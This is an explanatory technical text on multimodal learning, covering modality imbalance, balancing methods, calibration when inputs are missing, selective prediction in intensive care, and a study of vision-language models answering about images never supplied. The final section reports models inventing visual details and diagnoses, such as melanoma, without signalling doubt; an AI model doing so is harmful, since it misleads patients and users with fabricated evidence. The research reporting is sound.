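2. The network converts the sums into probabilities. The gap between 1 and the probability of the correct answer is the error signal.
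3. Training passes the same error signal to both channels, and each changes its weights in proportion to it.
4. The channel with the easier patterns raises the score of the correct answer first, so the error signal shrinks.
5. The other channel now receives only small corrections, even if it has learned very little.

With audio scores a and video scores v, the error signal for the correct answer y is

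$$g=1-\frac{e^{a_y+v_y}}{\sum_c e^{a_c+v_c}}$$

The formula contains only the sum of the scores, so a correct answer reduces the corrections to both channels, whichever channel produced it.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and each channel's score is its contribution to the log-odds of the correct one. Audio is easier to learn, so each training step adds 0.1g to its score but only 0.01g to the video score. The last two columns show the video channel when it trains alone.

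| Steps | Audio score | Video score | Error signal | Video score, alone | Error signal, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.42 | 0.009 | 2.2 | 0.10 |

After 1,000 steps, the joint network gives the correct answer a probability of 99%. Without the audio score, the probability would be 60%, compared with 90% for a video network trained alone. More training would not fix this in practice, because the joint network would need over 200 billion steps to raise its video score to 2.2.

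Du and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a simplified model in which a network learns the most predictive features first and stops when it makes no more errors on the training examples. A network with two inputs stops after learning fewer features from each than it would from that input alone. It therefore lacks the features it would need for new examples in which the most predictive ones are absent.

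### Greedy learning

Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed the greedy learner hypothesis: a network comes to rely on the channel from which it learns fastest and does not go on to learn from the others. To test it, they needed a measure of reliance. Their networks had one branch per channel, with fusion layers that passed information between the branches. They compared each branch's normal accuracy, A, with its accuracy A′ when an average over the training data replaced the information from the other channel. For a branch that reads colour video and receives depth information from the other branch, the conditional utilisation rate of depth is

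$$u(\text{depth}\mid\text{colour})=\frac{A-A'}{A}$$

In one network that recognised hand gestures, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth, while the depth branch lost only 1% without colour.

Wu and colleagues also gave networks two identical copies of one channel. Over many training runs, the imbalance favoured each copy about equally often. With two different channels, it favoured one of them on average. They found that a stronger penalty on large weights, a common protection against overfitting, made the imbalance worse.

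A synthetic test shows how much harm the input that a network learns fastest can do. Each example contained a grey image of a handwritten digit and a coloured one, and colour almost determined the digit in the training data but not in the test data. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99% accuracy, while one trained on both reached 45%. Colour was easy to learn, and the second network could fit most of the training data without learning the digits' shapes.

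### Competition from random starting values

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that something similar can happen even when neither channel contains a false clue. In their model, every class has its own feature in each channel, but the signal in a channel is occasionally too weak to identify the class. The network has one layer per channel, adds the layers' outputs and learns by gradient descent from random starting weights. Its final layer is fixed, and the proof requires a large number of classes.

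For each class, the two channels' features start with slightly different strengths in the network. Early in training, a feature of strength Γ grows approximately as

$$\Gamma_{t+1}\approx\Gamma_t+\eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1},\qquad q\ge 3$$

where η is the learning rate and A is roughly constant. Growth therefore accelerates with strength. If q is 3 and two features with the same A start at 0.011 and 0.010, the second has reached only about 0.10 when the first reaches 1, so a lead of 10% has become tenfold. The winning feature then reduces the error signal, and the other stays near its starting value. A more informative channel usually has better odds, but the weaker one can still win.

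The joint network's error rate is approximately a weighted average of the two single-channel error rates, so the network cannot clearly outperform the better channel alone. If the channels fail on 1% and 3% of cases and the network relies on each equally often, it fails on about 2%. A network that used both channels fully would fail mainly when both signals were weak. If weak signals occurred independently in the two channels, that would be 0.03% of cases.

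The theorem guarantees less damage to a losing encoder than the paper suggests. It gives an error rate of at least 1/K for K classes, which Huang and colleagues describe as almost random guessing, but random guessing has an error rate of 1 − 1/K. With 100 classes, random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time, while the theorem guarantees an error rate of only 1%, about what a channel would have if it failed on one class. The proof supports the mechanism, but the size of the effect in practice has to be measured in experiments like those in the earlier table.

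### Remedies and their limits

Peng and colleagues' remedy, OGM-GE, slows the stronger channel's learning. At each step it estimates the probability that each channel alone gives the correct answer. If the probabilities differ, it multiplies the stronger channel's corrections by 1 − tanh(αρ), where ρ is the ratio of the higher probability to the lower and the designer chooses α. With ρ = 2 and α = 0.5, the factor is 0.24. OGM-GE also adds random noise to the corrections, which tends to help networks generalise. In the audio and video illustration, cutting the audio corrections to a quarter throughout would raise the video score after 1,000 steps from 0.42 to 1.0, still less than half of what video achieves alone.

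Another remedy gives each channel its own loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so that training keeps correcting that channel when another succeeds. Wang and colleagues weighted these losses by how much each channel improved on new examples, divided by the square of how much it overfitted. This raised accuracy on the action videos to 75.8%, about three points higher than with colour frames alone. They compare the rule to inverse-variance weighting, and it similarly assumes that the channels' overfitting is uncorrelated. Separate losses are not enough if information can still cross between branches, as it could in Wu and colleagues' networks, which had separate losses and were still greedy.

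Designers can also drop channels at random during training, so that the network has to work without them. Wu and colleagues tried a variant that sometimes cut a branch off from the other channel's information. It raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 45% to 74%. Choosing the branch by its measured learning speed raised accuracy on the digits to 91%, but added only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points on gestures and three-dimensional objects.

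Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos (2026), in *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, tested OGM-GE and several other balancing methods on videos of people giving opinions. On the smaller of two datasets, plain joint training on audio and video scored 54.9%, and all six balancing variants scored 1.2 to 7.6 points lower. With text and video, balancing changed the score by between −0.9 and +1.2 points. On the larger dataset, no method changed the score by more than 0.8 points. Training each encoder alone before joint training scored higher than any balancing method on text and video, but it also scored lower than plain joint training on audio and video.

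Their explanation is that these methods measure how quickly a channel fits the training data, which can differ from how useful it is. In one synthetic test, the fast channel carried a real signal, and OGM-GE lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% by suppressing it. In another, the fast channel carried a false signal that was absent from the test data. OGM-GE suppressed that channel too, but too weakly to help, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%.

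These results come from simple networks and a task in which text is usually the best guide, so they do not show that balancing never works. On CREMA-D, where joint training neglects the better channel, Li and colleagues' method raised accuracy from 61.1% to 78.5%. Similarly, the newer method in *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026), combined with OGM-GE, gained 2.31 points on CREMA-D but nothing measurable on two sentiment datasets dominated by text, and it lost 0.6 to 4.6 points in some other settings. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that helping the suppressed channel early in training is what prevents the imbalance. Balancing does not correct how far the finished model depends on each channel, as *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) points out, so even well-trained encoders may not be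 enough.

Training the channels separately and combining their predictions avoids the competition between them. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026), such ensembles beat late fusion on synthetic image data at every level of imbalance tested. But such ensembles cannot find patterns that exist only in the combination of inputs. Kaffeza and colleagues built a task in which each channel alone did about as well as chance. Joint training reached 88%, and OGM reduced that to 76%.

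### Justified reliance and neglect

Relying mainly on one channel can also be correct. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025), in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, argue that networks should also use inverse-variance weighting for their channels, so equal influence is best only if the channels' predictions have equal variances. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025), a comparison of balancing methods, warns that too much balance can make a model give too little weight to its most informative channel.

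The argument is sound in principle, but Wei and colleagues' derivation leaves out correlation between the channels' errors. Their method also estimates a channel's variance from how spread out its predicted probabilities are, so a channel that assigns high probability to a wrong answer gains influence. As evidence, they increased the audio corrections fivefold on CREMA-D, where audio was already the stronger branch of the joint network, and accuracy rose. But Li and colleagues found that video is the better channel when each is trained alone. The experiment therefore shows that more balance is not always better, but it does not show that the network's reliance on audio was justified.

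An engineer can tell justified reliance on one channel from neglect of another by comparing each channel trained alone, the same channel inside the joint network, and the full joint network, all on new examples. CREMA-D is a clear case of neglect because video does well alone but badly inside the network, and video alone beats the joint network. On CMU-MOSEI, a sentiment dataset, Li and colleagues found that text alone and a network with text and audio both scored 80.9%. Their balancing method raised the joint score by only 0.9 points, so the network had lost little by relying on text.

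A channel may have a low utilisation rate because it has nothing to add, but one that performs poorly by itself may still be useful in combination with another. *SHAPE* (2022) measures both the individual contributions of channels and the cooperation between them. In one of its tasks, judging how one sentence relates to another, the first sentence alone gave 34% accuracy and the second 66%. Late fusion reached only 70%, but a network that combined the sentences earlier reached 85%, with a much higher cooperation score.

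The same caution applies to large pretrained models. *Physics-based phenomenological characterization of cross-modal bias in multimodal models* (2026) found that when Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3n received a face and a voice, their errors closely resembled those they made with the face alone. This shows that the face dominates, but calling it neglect of the voice would require evidence that the voice contained information the models could have used.

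### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

Shakhovska and colleagues' two models scored the same because the input they treated differently was inactive in the test data. Similarly, when a model neglects one input, the problem goes unnoticed as long as the input it favours works in the test data. The original question-answering dataset had this weakness because its test questions contained the same verbal clues as its training questions. Measuring how confidence changes when an input is missing requires a separate test.

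Suppose two networks receive sound and video of a machine and decide whether it is faulty. Both are right 95% of the time when both channels work. If the microphone fails, one network, which relies entirely on sound, falls to 50%, the same as a coin toss, and the other falls to 85%. If the microphone has failed in 1% of the test examples, the networks score 94.55% and 94.9%. The 0.35-point difference is well within the sampling error of a test with 1,000 examples. Removing the sound from all 1,000 would increase the difference to 35 points.

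## Calibrating classifiers that combine inputs (from 2017)

When the microphone in the earlier example fails, both networks become less accurate. An operator could cope with this if the reported confidence dropped too, but often it doesn't, and sometimes it rises. The standard correction for overconfident classifiers dates from 2017 and adjusts the confidence of all of a network's answers in the same way, whichever channels they came from.

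### Temperature scaling

A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. In many modern networks the scores lie too far apart, which makes the probabilities too extreme. Chuan Guo and colleagues recommended dividing every score by a single number, the temperature T, before the conversion:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. An engineer chooses T by finding the value that makes the correct labels most probable on labelled examples the network has not trained on. The class with the highest score stays the same, so temperature scaling changes the network's confidence without changing its predictions.

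The better of the two networks is right 95% of the time with both channels and 85% of the time without sound. If its scores for "faulty" and "healthy" always differ by 5.9, its confidence is 99.7%. On complete inputs, a temperature of 2 lowers this to the correct 95%. If the microphone fails and the scores still differ by 5.9, the confidence stays at 95%, although a temperature of 3.4 would be needed to lower it to the correct 85%. No finite temperature would be high enough for the network that relies entirely on sound, because its accuracy without sound is 50%, and a confidence of 50% requires equal scores.

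Adding incomplete inputs to the fitting data does not solve this. If half the examples lack sound, the best single temperature is 2.7, and the better network's confidence is 90% on every input. Its expected calibration error (ECE) over the whole set is zero, but its confidence is five points too low with sound and five points too high without it. A separate temperature for each combination of channels would correct both errors if the system can detect which channels are working, but a broken microphone that delivers a steady hum still looks like a working one.

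### Confidence that rises when a channel is removed

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, proposed a principle for classifiers with several inputs: confidence should not increase when a channel is removed. They measured how often existing networks break it. Starting from all the channels, they removed one at random, compared the confidence before and after, and repeated this until one channel was left. The violating ranking rate (VRR) is the share of these comparisons in which confidence rose:

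$$\mathrm{VRR}=\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{Conf}(x^{T})>\mathrm{Conf}(x^{S})\bigr),\qquad T\subset S$$

Here S is the larger set of channels and T is the set left after the removal. Confidence means the probability of the most likely class, even if that class changes.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss whenever this happens:

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{Conf}(x^{T})-\mathrm{Conf}(x^{S})\bigr)$$

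If a network is 90% confident with two channels and 96% confident with one, the penalty is 0.06 times a weight that the designer chooses. If it is 84% confident with one channel, there is no penalty. An earlier version that always rewarded a larger drop in confidence made the networks extremely unsure whenever a channel was missing.

The table gives violating rates for two networks that accept incomplete inputs. CPM-Nets works directly with the available channels, while MIWAE first reconstructs the missing ones.

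| Data | CPM-Nets | With penalty | MIWAE | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware (TUANDROMD) | 23.4% | 12.6% | 39.2% | 8.4% |
| Faces (YaleB) | 39.2% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.6% | 3.2% | 33.8% | 30.0% |
| Birds (CUB) | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| Animals | 44.4% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 8.6% |

A third network, MMTM, recognises types of room from colour and depth images. It needs both to run, so the researchers corrupted one instead of removing it, for example by adding strong noise. Confidence rose after this in 58.1% of comparisons on one dataset and 57.1% on another, and the penalty lowered these rates to 47.0% and 52.6%.

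Giving one channel less weight for every example would not have the same effect, because predictions for different examples relied too heavily on different channels. Across repeated training runs of MMTM, the violating rate correlated with the greedy learning described earlier, at 0.94 on one dataset and 0.92 on the other.

The penalty also made some networks more robust. With strong noise on the first channel of the bird data, it raised the accuracy of CPM-Nets from 71.2% to 81.1%. The gains for MMTM were mostly under 1.5 points, and the penalty sometimes lowered accuracy when there was heavy noise on several channels of the digit data.

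A classifier can have a low violating rate and still be poorly calibrated. On the bird data, CPM-Nets had the lowest rate in the table and was right 87% of the time, but its log loss, the average of −ln p for the correct class, was 2.05. Spreading the probability evenly over the ten classes would have given 2.30. The network's typical probability for the correct bird was therefore only 13%, which is severe underconfidence. Adding the penalty did not change the log loss. Several of the datasets are also an imperfect test of separate inputs. In the animal data, for example, the two "channels" are features that two networks extracted from the same pictures.

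### When confidence should rise

The principle holds on average, because more information should leave less uncertainty, but it can fail in a single case. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely beforehand and the two channels' errors are independent. Channel 1 gives A a probability of 95%, and channel 2 gives B a probability of 90%. The odds for A are 19 to 1 from the first channel and 1 to 9 from the second, so the combined odds are 19 to 9, a probability of 68%. Removing channel 2 should raise the confidence in A from 68% to 95%, and removing channel 1 should change the answer to B, with a confidence of 90%.

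How often this happens depends on how often the channels disagree. If channel 1 is right 95% of the time and channel 2 is right 90% of the time, a perfectly calibrated classifier behaves as follows.

| Channels | Share of cases | Confidence with both | Confidence with channel 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 86% | 99.4% | 95% |
| Disagree | 14% | 67.9% | 95% |

Adding a channel never lowers the average confidence, which is 95% with both channels, 95% with channel 1 alone and 90% with channel 2 alone. But this ideal classifier has a violating rate of 14%. The penalty would push it away from the correct probabilities, because it could reduce the penalty only by reporting more than 68% when the channels disagree, or by reporting less than 95% with channel 1 alone or less than 90% with channel 2 alone.

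Ma and colleagues support their principle with a result about mutual information, which is an average over all cases and so does not justify a rule for each case. The penalty can still help a network that breaks the principle far more often than an ideal classifier would, and rates near 58% look too high to be fully explained by genuine disagreement between channels. But the ideal rate for a real dataset is unknown, so a drop from 17.6% to 3.2% could be an improvement or an overcorrection. Measuring the calibration error separately for each combination of channels would be a more direct way to tell.

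### A drop in confidence as a warning

In the example, the fused confidence falls below that of a single channel for 90% of wrong answers but only 10% of right ones. This drop is a useful warning of error, and the classifier produces it by combining the evidence correctly.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* also found this drop, which it calls confidence degradation, in trained networks. The drop was more common among wrong answers than right ones on all four of its action-recognition datasets, by 22.0% on Kinetics-600, 23.1% on EPIC-Kitchens, 32.4% on HMDB51 and 52.4% on HAC. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. It treats the drop as a fault that training should remove, because extra channels cannot increase uncertainty on average. Its training method, ACR, has two parts.

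The first is a loss that compares the fused confidence c with the confidences c₁ and c₂ of the two branches:

$$L_{\mathrm{acl}}=\tfrac12\bigl[\max(0,\,c_1-c)+\max(0,\,c_2-c)\bigr]$$

For the channels above, this is half the sum of 0.27 and 0.22, or about 0.25. Training can reduce it by raising the fused confidence or lowering the branches' confidence. If the fused answer is wrong, the ordinary classification loss already lowers its confidence, so lowering the branches' confidence is the easier way to reduce the total. The branches should therefore learn not to be confidently wrong.

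The second part, feature swapping, creates artificial examples of conflicting inputs by swapping a block of 32 to 256 numbers in one channel's features with a block of the same length from the other's. The network learns to assign these examples partly to the true class and partly to an extra class for unreliable inputs. If the block has 64 numbers, a quarter of the maximum, the target is 75% for the true class and 25% for the extra one. The network uses the extra class only during training. The swaps are mild enough that the network still gives the same answer in 99.2% of cases, with confidence about 0.1 lower.

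The table shows what each part contributes on HMDB51. The third column gives the share of wrong answers that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the right ones. The last column gives the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds.

| Training | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.2% | 52.1% | 3.0% |
| With the confidence loss | 86.8% | 44.0% | 2.4% |
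| With feature swapping | 86.4% | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| With both | 87.2% | 42.0% | 2.0% |

The loss made wrong answers easier to detect, whereas they should have become harder to detect if it simply erased the warning. On HMDB51, it lowered the average fused confidence in wrong answers from 0.80 to 0.63 and raised confidence in right answers from 0.95 to 0.96. The other three datasets changed in the same direction, though less on EPIC-Kitchens, where confidence in wrong answers fell only from 0.73 to 0.69. Raising the weight of the loss from 0.2 to 2.0 steadily reduced the average error rate. Since 2.0 was the largest weight tried, it isn't clear where the benefit would end.

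After training, the fused confidence therefore seems to give the warning that previously came from comparing the branches. This helps a system that monitors only the fused confidence, but a monitor that compares the branches may become less effective, because the loss trains the network to avoid the difference that the monitor measures. The ablations do not report how often the drop still accompanies errors after training, or whether using both signals would detect more errors than the fused confidence alone. An engineer would need to check both before combining the loss with a monitor that compares the branches.

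Many confident errors remain. At the threshold in the table, the ordinary network would accept 72 wrong answers per 1,000 HMDB51 clips, and the network trained with both parts would accept 54. On EPIC-Kitchens, 71.6% of the wrong answers still passed.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network reports how much evidence it has as well as which answer the evidence favours. For each of K classes it outputs an amount of evidence e, which is zero or more. The probability of class k and the vacuity u, a measure of missing evidence, are

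$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad S=\sum_j (e_j+1)$$

With no evidence at all, every class has the same probability and u is 1. As evidence accumulates, u approaches zero.

Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, gives each channel its own evidential output and combines them with Dempster's rule, which for two channels a and b becomes

$$e_k=e_k^{a}+e_k^{b}+\frac{e_k^{a}\,e_k^{b}}{K}$$

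A missing channel contributes no evidence and leaves the result unchanged, so the system does not have to invent a replacement for it.

Vacuity indicates how much evidence there is, so it should not be used to detect conflict between channels. In the example of the two disagreeing channels, channel 1 has 18 units of evidence for A, which gives A a probability of 95% and a vacuity of 0.10. Channel 2 has 8 units for B, which gives B a probability of 90% and a vacuity of 0.20. Combining them gives A a probability of 68%, as before, but the vacuity falls to 0.07, which is lower than for either channel alone even though the two contradict each other.

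The rule also counts shared evidence twice, as it did in its original form. Moayedikia's network is prone to some double counting because it adds an output computed from all the channels after fusion, then combines this with the outputs of the individual channels as if it were independent of them.

The results on the sentiment dataset CMU-MOSEI are consistent with this. Text alone gave an accuracy of 45.3% and a vacuity of 0.242. Adding sound and video lowered the vacuity to 0.173, meaning the network's estimate of the evidence rose, but accuracy stayed at 45.3%. Moayedikia also cites work from 2022 showing that networks can reach the same training loss with different vacuities, so the training data do not fully determine what a given vacuity means.

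### Conformal prediction for each set of channels

Evidential outputs have no guarantee, so Moayedikia adds conformal prediction, which replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers. For a target of 90%, it works as follows.

1. Take labelled cases that the network did not train on, and keep those with the same channels present as the new case.
2. Give each case a score for how poorly its correct answer fits. Moayedikia uses 1 minus the probability of the correct answer, plus a multiple of the vacuity.
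3. Sort the n scores and take the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For the new case, compute the score of every possible answer and list those at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The correct answer therefore has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90 and being on the list. This argument works for any network, however badly calibrated, but a poor network will produce long lists.

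Moayedikia compared separate thresholds with a single threshold on three datasets. AVMNIST pairs images of digits with recordings of the spoken digits, and UR-FUNNY contains passages of talks labeled as humorous or not. The table shows coverage, the share of lists that contain the correct answer, for which the target was 90%.

| Data | Single threshold, all channels | Single threshold, some missing | Separate thresholds, all channels | Separate thresholds, some missing |
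|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVMNIST | 89.3% | 66.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| CMU-MOSEI | 87.9% | 94.3% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| UR-FUNNY | 90.2% | 95.1% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

Separate thresholds stay close to the target. Moayedikia attributes the single threshold's errors to pooling different combinations of channels, but pooling cannot fully explain them. A single threshold fitted on the same mixture as the test data should still reach about 90% coverage overall, and overall coverage on AVMNIST was 74.2%. The results look more like those of a threshold fitted mainly on complete inputs. They are good evidence that such a threshold fails when a channel is missing, but they probably overstate the advantage of separate thresholds over a single one fitted on the right mixture.

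The lists are also long. On AVMNIST they contain an average of 5.65 of the ten digits, and on CMU-MOSEI an average of 4.72 of the seven sentiment levels. On UR-FUNNY, which has only two possible answers, at least 72% of the lists contain both, which shows that the network is uncertain but leaves the decision to someone else.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases with the same channels present, so it may not hold for a particular patient, a rare class or a foggy day. Moayedikia notes that an exact guarantee for each input is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

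Separate thresholds also need more labelled data. Moayedikia suggests about 100 cases for each combination of channels. Three channels have seven possible combinations and five channels have 31, so a five-channel system would need around 3,100 labelled cases. If some combinations are too rare, similar ones can share a threshold, but the guarantee then applies only to the group as a whole, not to each combination in it.

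The argument about rankings fails if new cases differ from the labelled ones. Moayedikia quotes a bound for this situation, in which coverage is at least the target minus Δ. Here Δ is the total variation distance between the old and new data, meaning the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If a fifth of the cases in service came from conditions absent from the labelled data, Δ could be as much as 0.2, and a 90% guarantee would fall to 70%. Actual coverage might be higher, but measuring it would require new labels. Moayedikia did not test drift.

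A damaged channel causes a similar failure because the system chooses its threshold according to which channels are physically available. A camera with a dirty lens still sends images, so the system applies the threshold for complete inputs. The labelled cases used to set that threshold came from working cameras, so the guarantee no longer applies. Moayedikia tested removing channels but not damaging them. The 66.7% coverage on AVMNIST suggests how far coverage can fall when the threshold does not match the information the network receives.

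### Selective prediction in intensive care

Hospitals could use confidence more simply by accepting a model's confident answers and passing uncertain cases to a doctor. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* with data from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The models used a chest X-ray and a time series from the patient's electronic record to estimate the probability of each of 25 conditions. The researchers trained the models on 7,841 cases and repeated the training five times with different random starting values.

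The main fused model, MedFuse, joins the features of the two channels before a final classifier. Two measures describe its performance. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Selective AUROC summarises the same measure for the patients that remain as the model refuses more and more of its uncertain cases. These are averages over the 25 conditions:

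| Model | AUROC | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 1.4% |
| X-ray only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 9.4% |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |
| MedFuse with temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0% |
| MedFuse with extra weight on rare conditions | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9% |

MedFuse's score fell from 0.739 to 0.705 when it refused uncertain cases, though refusals should have made its remaining answers more reliable. Lechuga López and colleagues say that fusion substantially degrades selective prediction. Their averages do not support such a strong claim, since MedFuse did better than either channel alone on both measures and lost less from refusals than the model with records only. More importantly, refusals made all three models worse on average.

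Temperature scaling made almost no difference. For a yes-or-no question, it changes the confidence scores but not their order, so a system that declines to answer for the least confident tenth of cases still declines for the same patients.

The averages also conceal large differences between conditions. These are some of the results for MedFuse:

| Condition | Share of patients | ECE, all patients | ECE, patients with the condition | AUROC | Selective AUROC |
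|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 8.6% | 0.8% | 86.9% | 0.713 | 0.633 |
| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8.0% | 0.9% | 50.6% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Diabetes with complications | 11.8% | 1.2% | 47.1% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Congestive heart failure | 31.0% | 4.5% | 24.1% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5% | 3.4% | 12.1% | 0.718 | 0.755 |

The three rarer conditions have the lowest overall calibration errors, and they are also the ones for which refusals did harm. The overall ECE for heart attacks was only 0.8%, but among patients who had a heart attack, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 87 points, which means the model nearly always confidently answered "no" for them.

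Much of this gap, which Lechuga López and colleagues interpret as severe miscalibration, would occur even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives every patient an 8.6% probability of a heart attack. Its overall ECE is zero because 8.6% of patients have one. For those patients, it answers "no" with 91.4% confidence and is always wrong, so the gap is 91.4 points. For everyone else, it gives the same answer and is always right, so the gap is 8.6 points. MedFuse's gaps were similar, at 86.9 and 8.1 points. The main problem seems to be that MedFuse has too little information to recognise a heart attack and, because heart attacks are rare, answers "no" with high confidence.

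This also helps to explain why refusals can backfire. The model refuses the cases whose probabilities are closest to 50%. When a condition is rare, most patients have a probability far below that, and those near 50% often have the condition. Sending them to a doctor is right, but selective AUROC then no longer counts them as successes. The remaining patients with the condition are mostly those the model rated as low risk, and no doctor will review them. Part of the fall in the score therefore comes from how it is calculated, but the model is also confidently missing patients who have the condition.

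The researchers also found in two other fused models, DrFuse and MeTra, that larger calibration error among patients with a condition was associated with worse selective scores. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised MedFuse's average selective AUROC to 0.764, although the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant. It also more than doubled the overall ECE. A hospital that chose between these versions by ECE would pick the temperature-scaled version, whose selective scores hardly changed, over the version with the best selective AUROC.

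The test patients all had both an X-ray and a record and came from the same hospital as the training patients, so the confident misses occurred without any missing input or change in the data.

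## Answers about images that were never supplied (2025 to 2026)

In March 2026, a Stanford study found that leading vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, usually described an image when none had been supplied. A missing image should be easy for such a model to notice and report. The study, *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), uses its title for an answer that describes details of an image nobody supplied, without any sign of doubt. It distinguishes this from a hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it has received. A mirage can contain the correct answer, but the visual evidence given for it is always invented.

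### Two hundred questions without pictures

Their test, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, tissue samples, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The researchers sent each question with no image and no further instructions, then used GPT-5 to check whether the response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

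The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages (answers about images that were never supplied) over 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a count of exactly 98 people for a missing image of a crowd.

Asadi and colleagues then told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations. This raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised it sharply. Models normally acknowledged a missing image more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through their programming interfaces, but the attachment line removed that advantage. An application that adds such a line whether or not the upload worked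 would therefore encourage the failure.

The judge checked whether a reply admitted that the image was missing, not whether it invented a description, so a vague or empty reply could also count as a mirage. The rates may therefore be somewhat too high.

### Invented diagnoses

In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, tissue slide or photograph of a mole, 200 times for each type of image. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most frequent results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment and melanoma, so a patient whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis.

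The size of this bias towards diagnosing disease is uncertain, because the test used one model and a prompt that referred to a nonexistent attachment and asked for a final diagnosis. The opposite error also occurs. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that was never supplied, which could falsely reassure someone who was ill.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from six standard benchmarks and compared the accuracy of four models with and without them:

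$$\text{mirage score}=\frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

These figures include lucky guesses. The questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, were all yes-or-no, so random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scored 70% with images and guessed randomly without them would have a mirage score of 71%, even though it had used no information from the text. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies removes this effect. The study gives enough detail to do this for three benchmarks, with a chance rate of 20% for the first two and 25% for the third.

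| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
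| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

Both models clearly beat chance without images, so the text helped considerably, but less than the uncorrected scores suggest. According to the study, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark. That doesn't hold for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks here, where adding images raised accuracy by 37 and 40 points. The accuracies without images come from a later part of the study, so the runs may have differed.

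The researchers trained a small text-only language model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This result does not measure the small model's ability to read X-rays. The model had seen 100,000 examples of how the benchmark's questions and answers go together, which the radiologists had not. As with the question-answering datasets of 2015, the wording revealed answers. The small model also wrote explanations that resembled human ones and cited visual findings, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model used the image.

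GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, telling it lowered accuracy in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model that answers as if an image were present uses hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. The drop is fairly well supported, but the explanation is less certain, since they compared one model under one wording. Whatever the explanation, benchmark designers often ask a model to guess without images to find questions that don't need them, and the drop means that this method will miss some.

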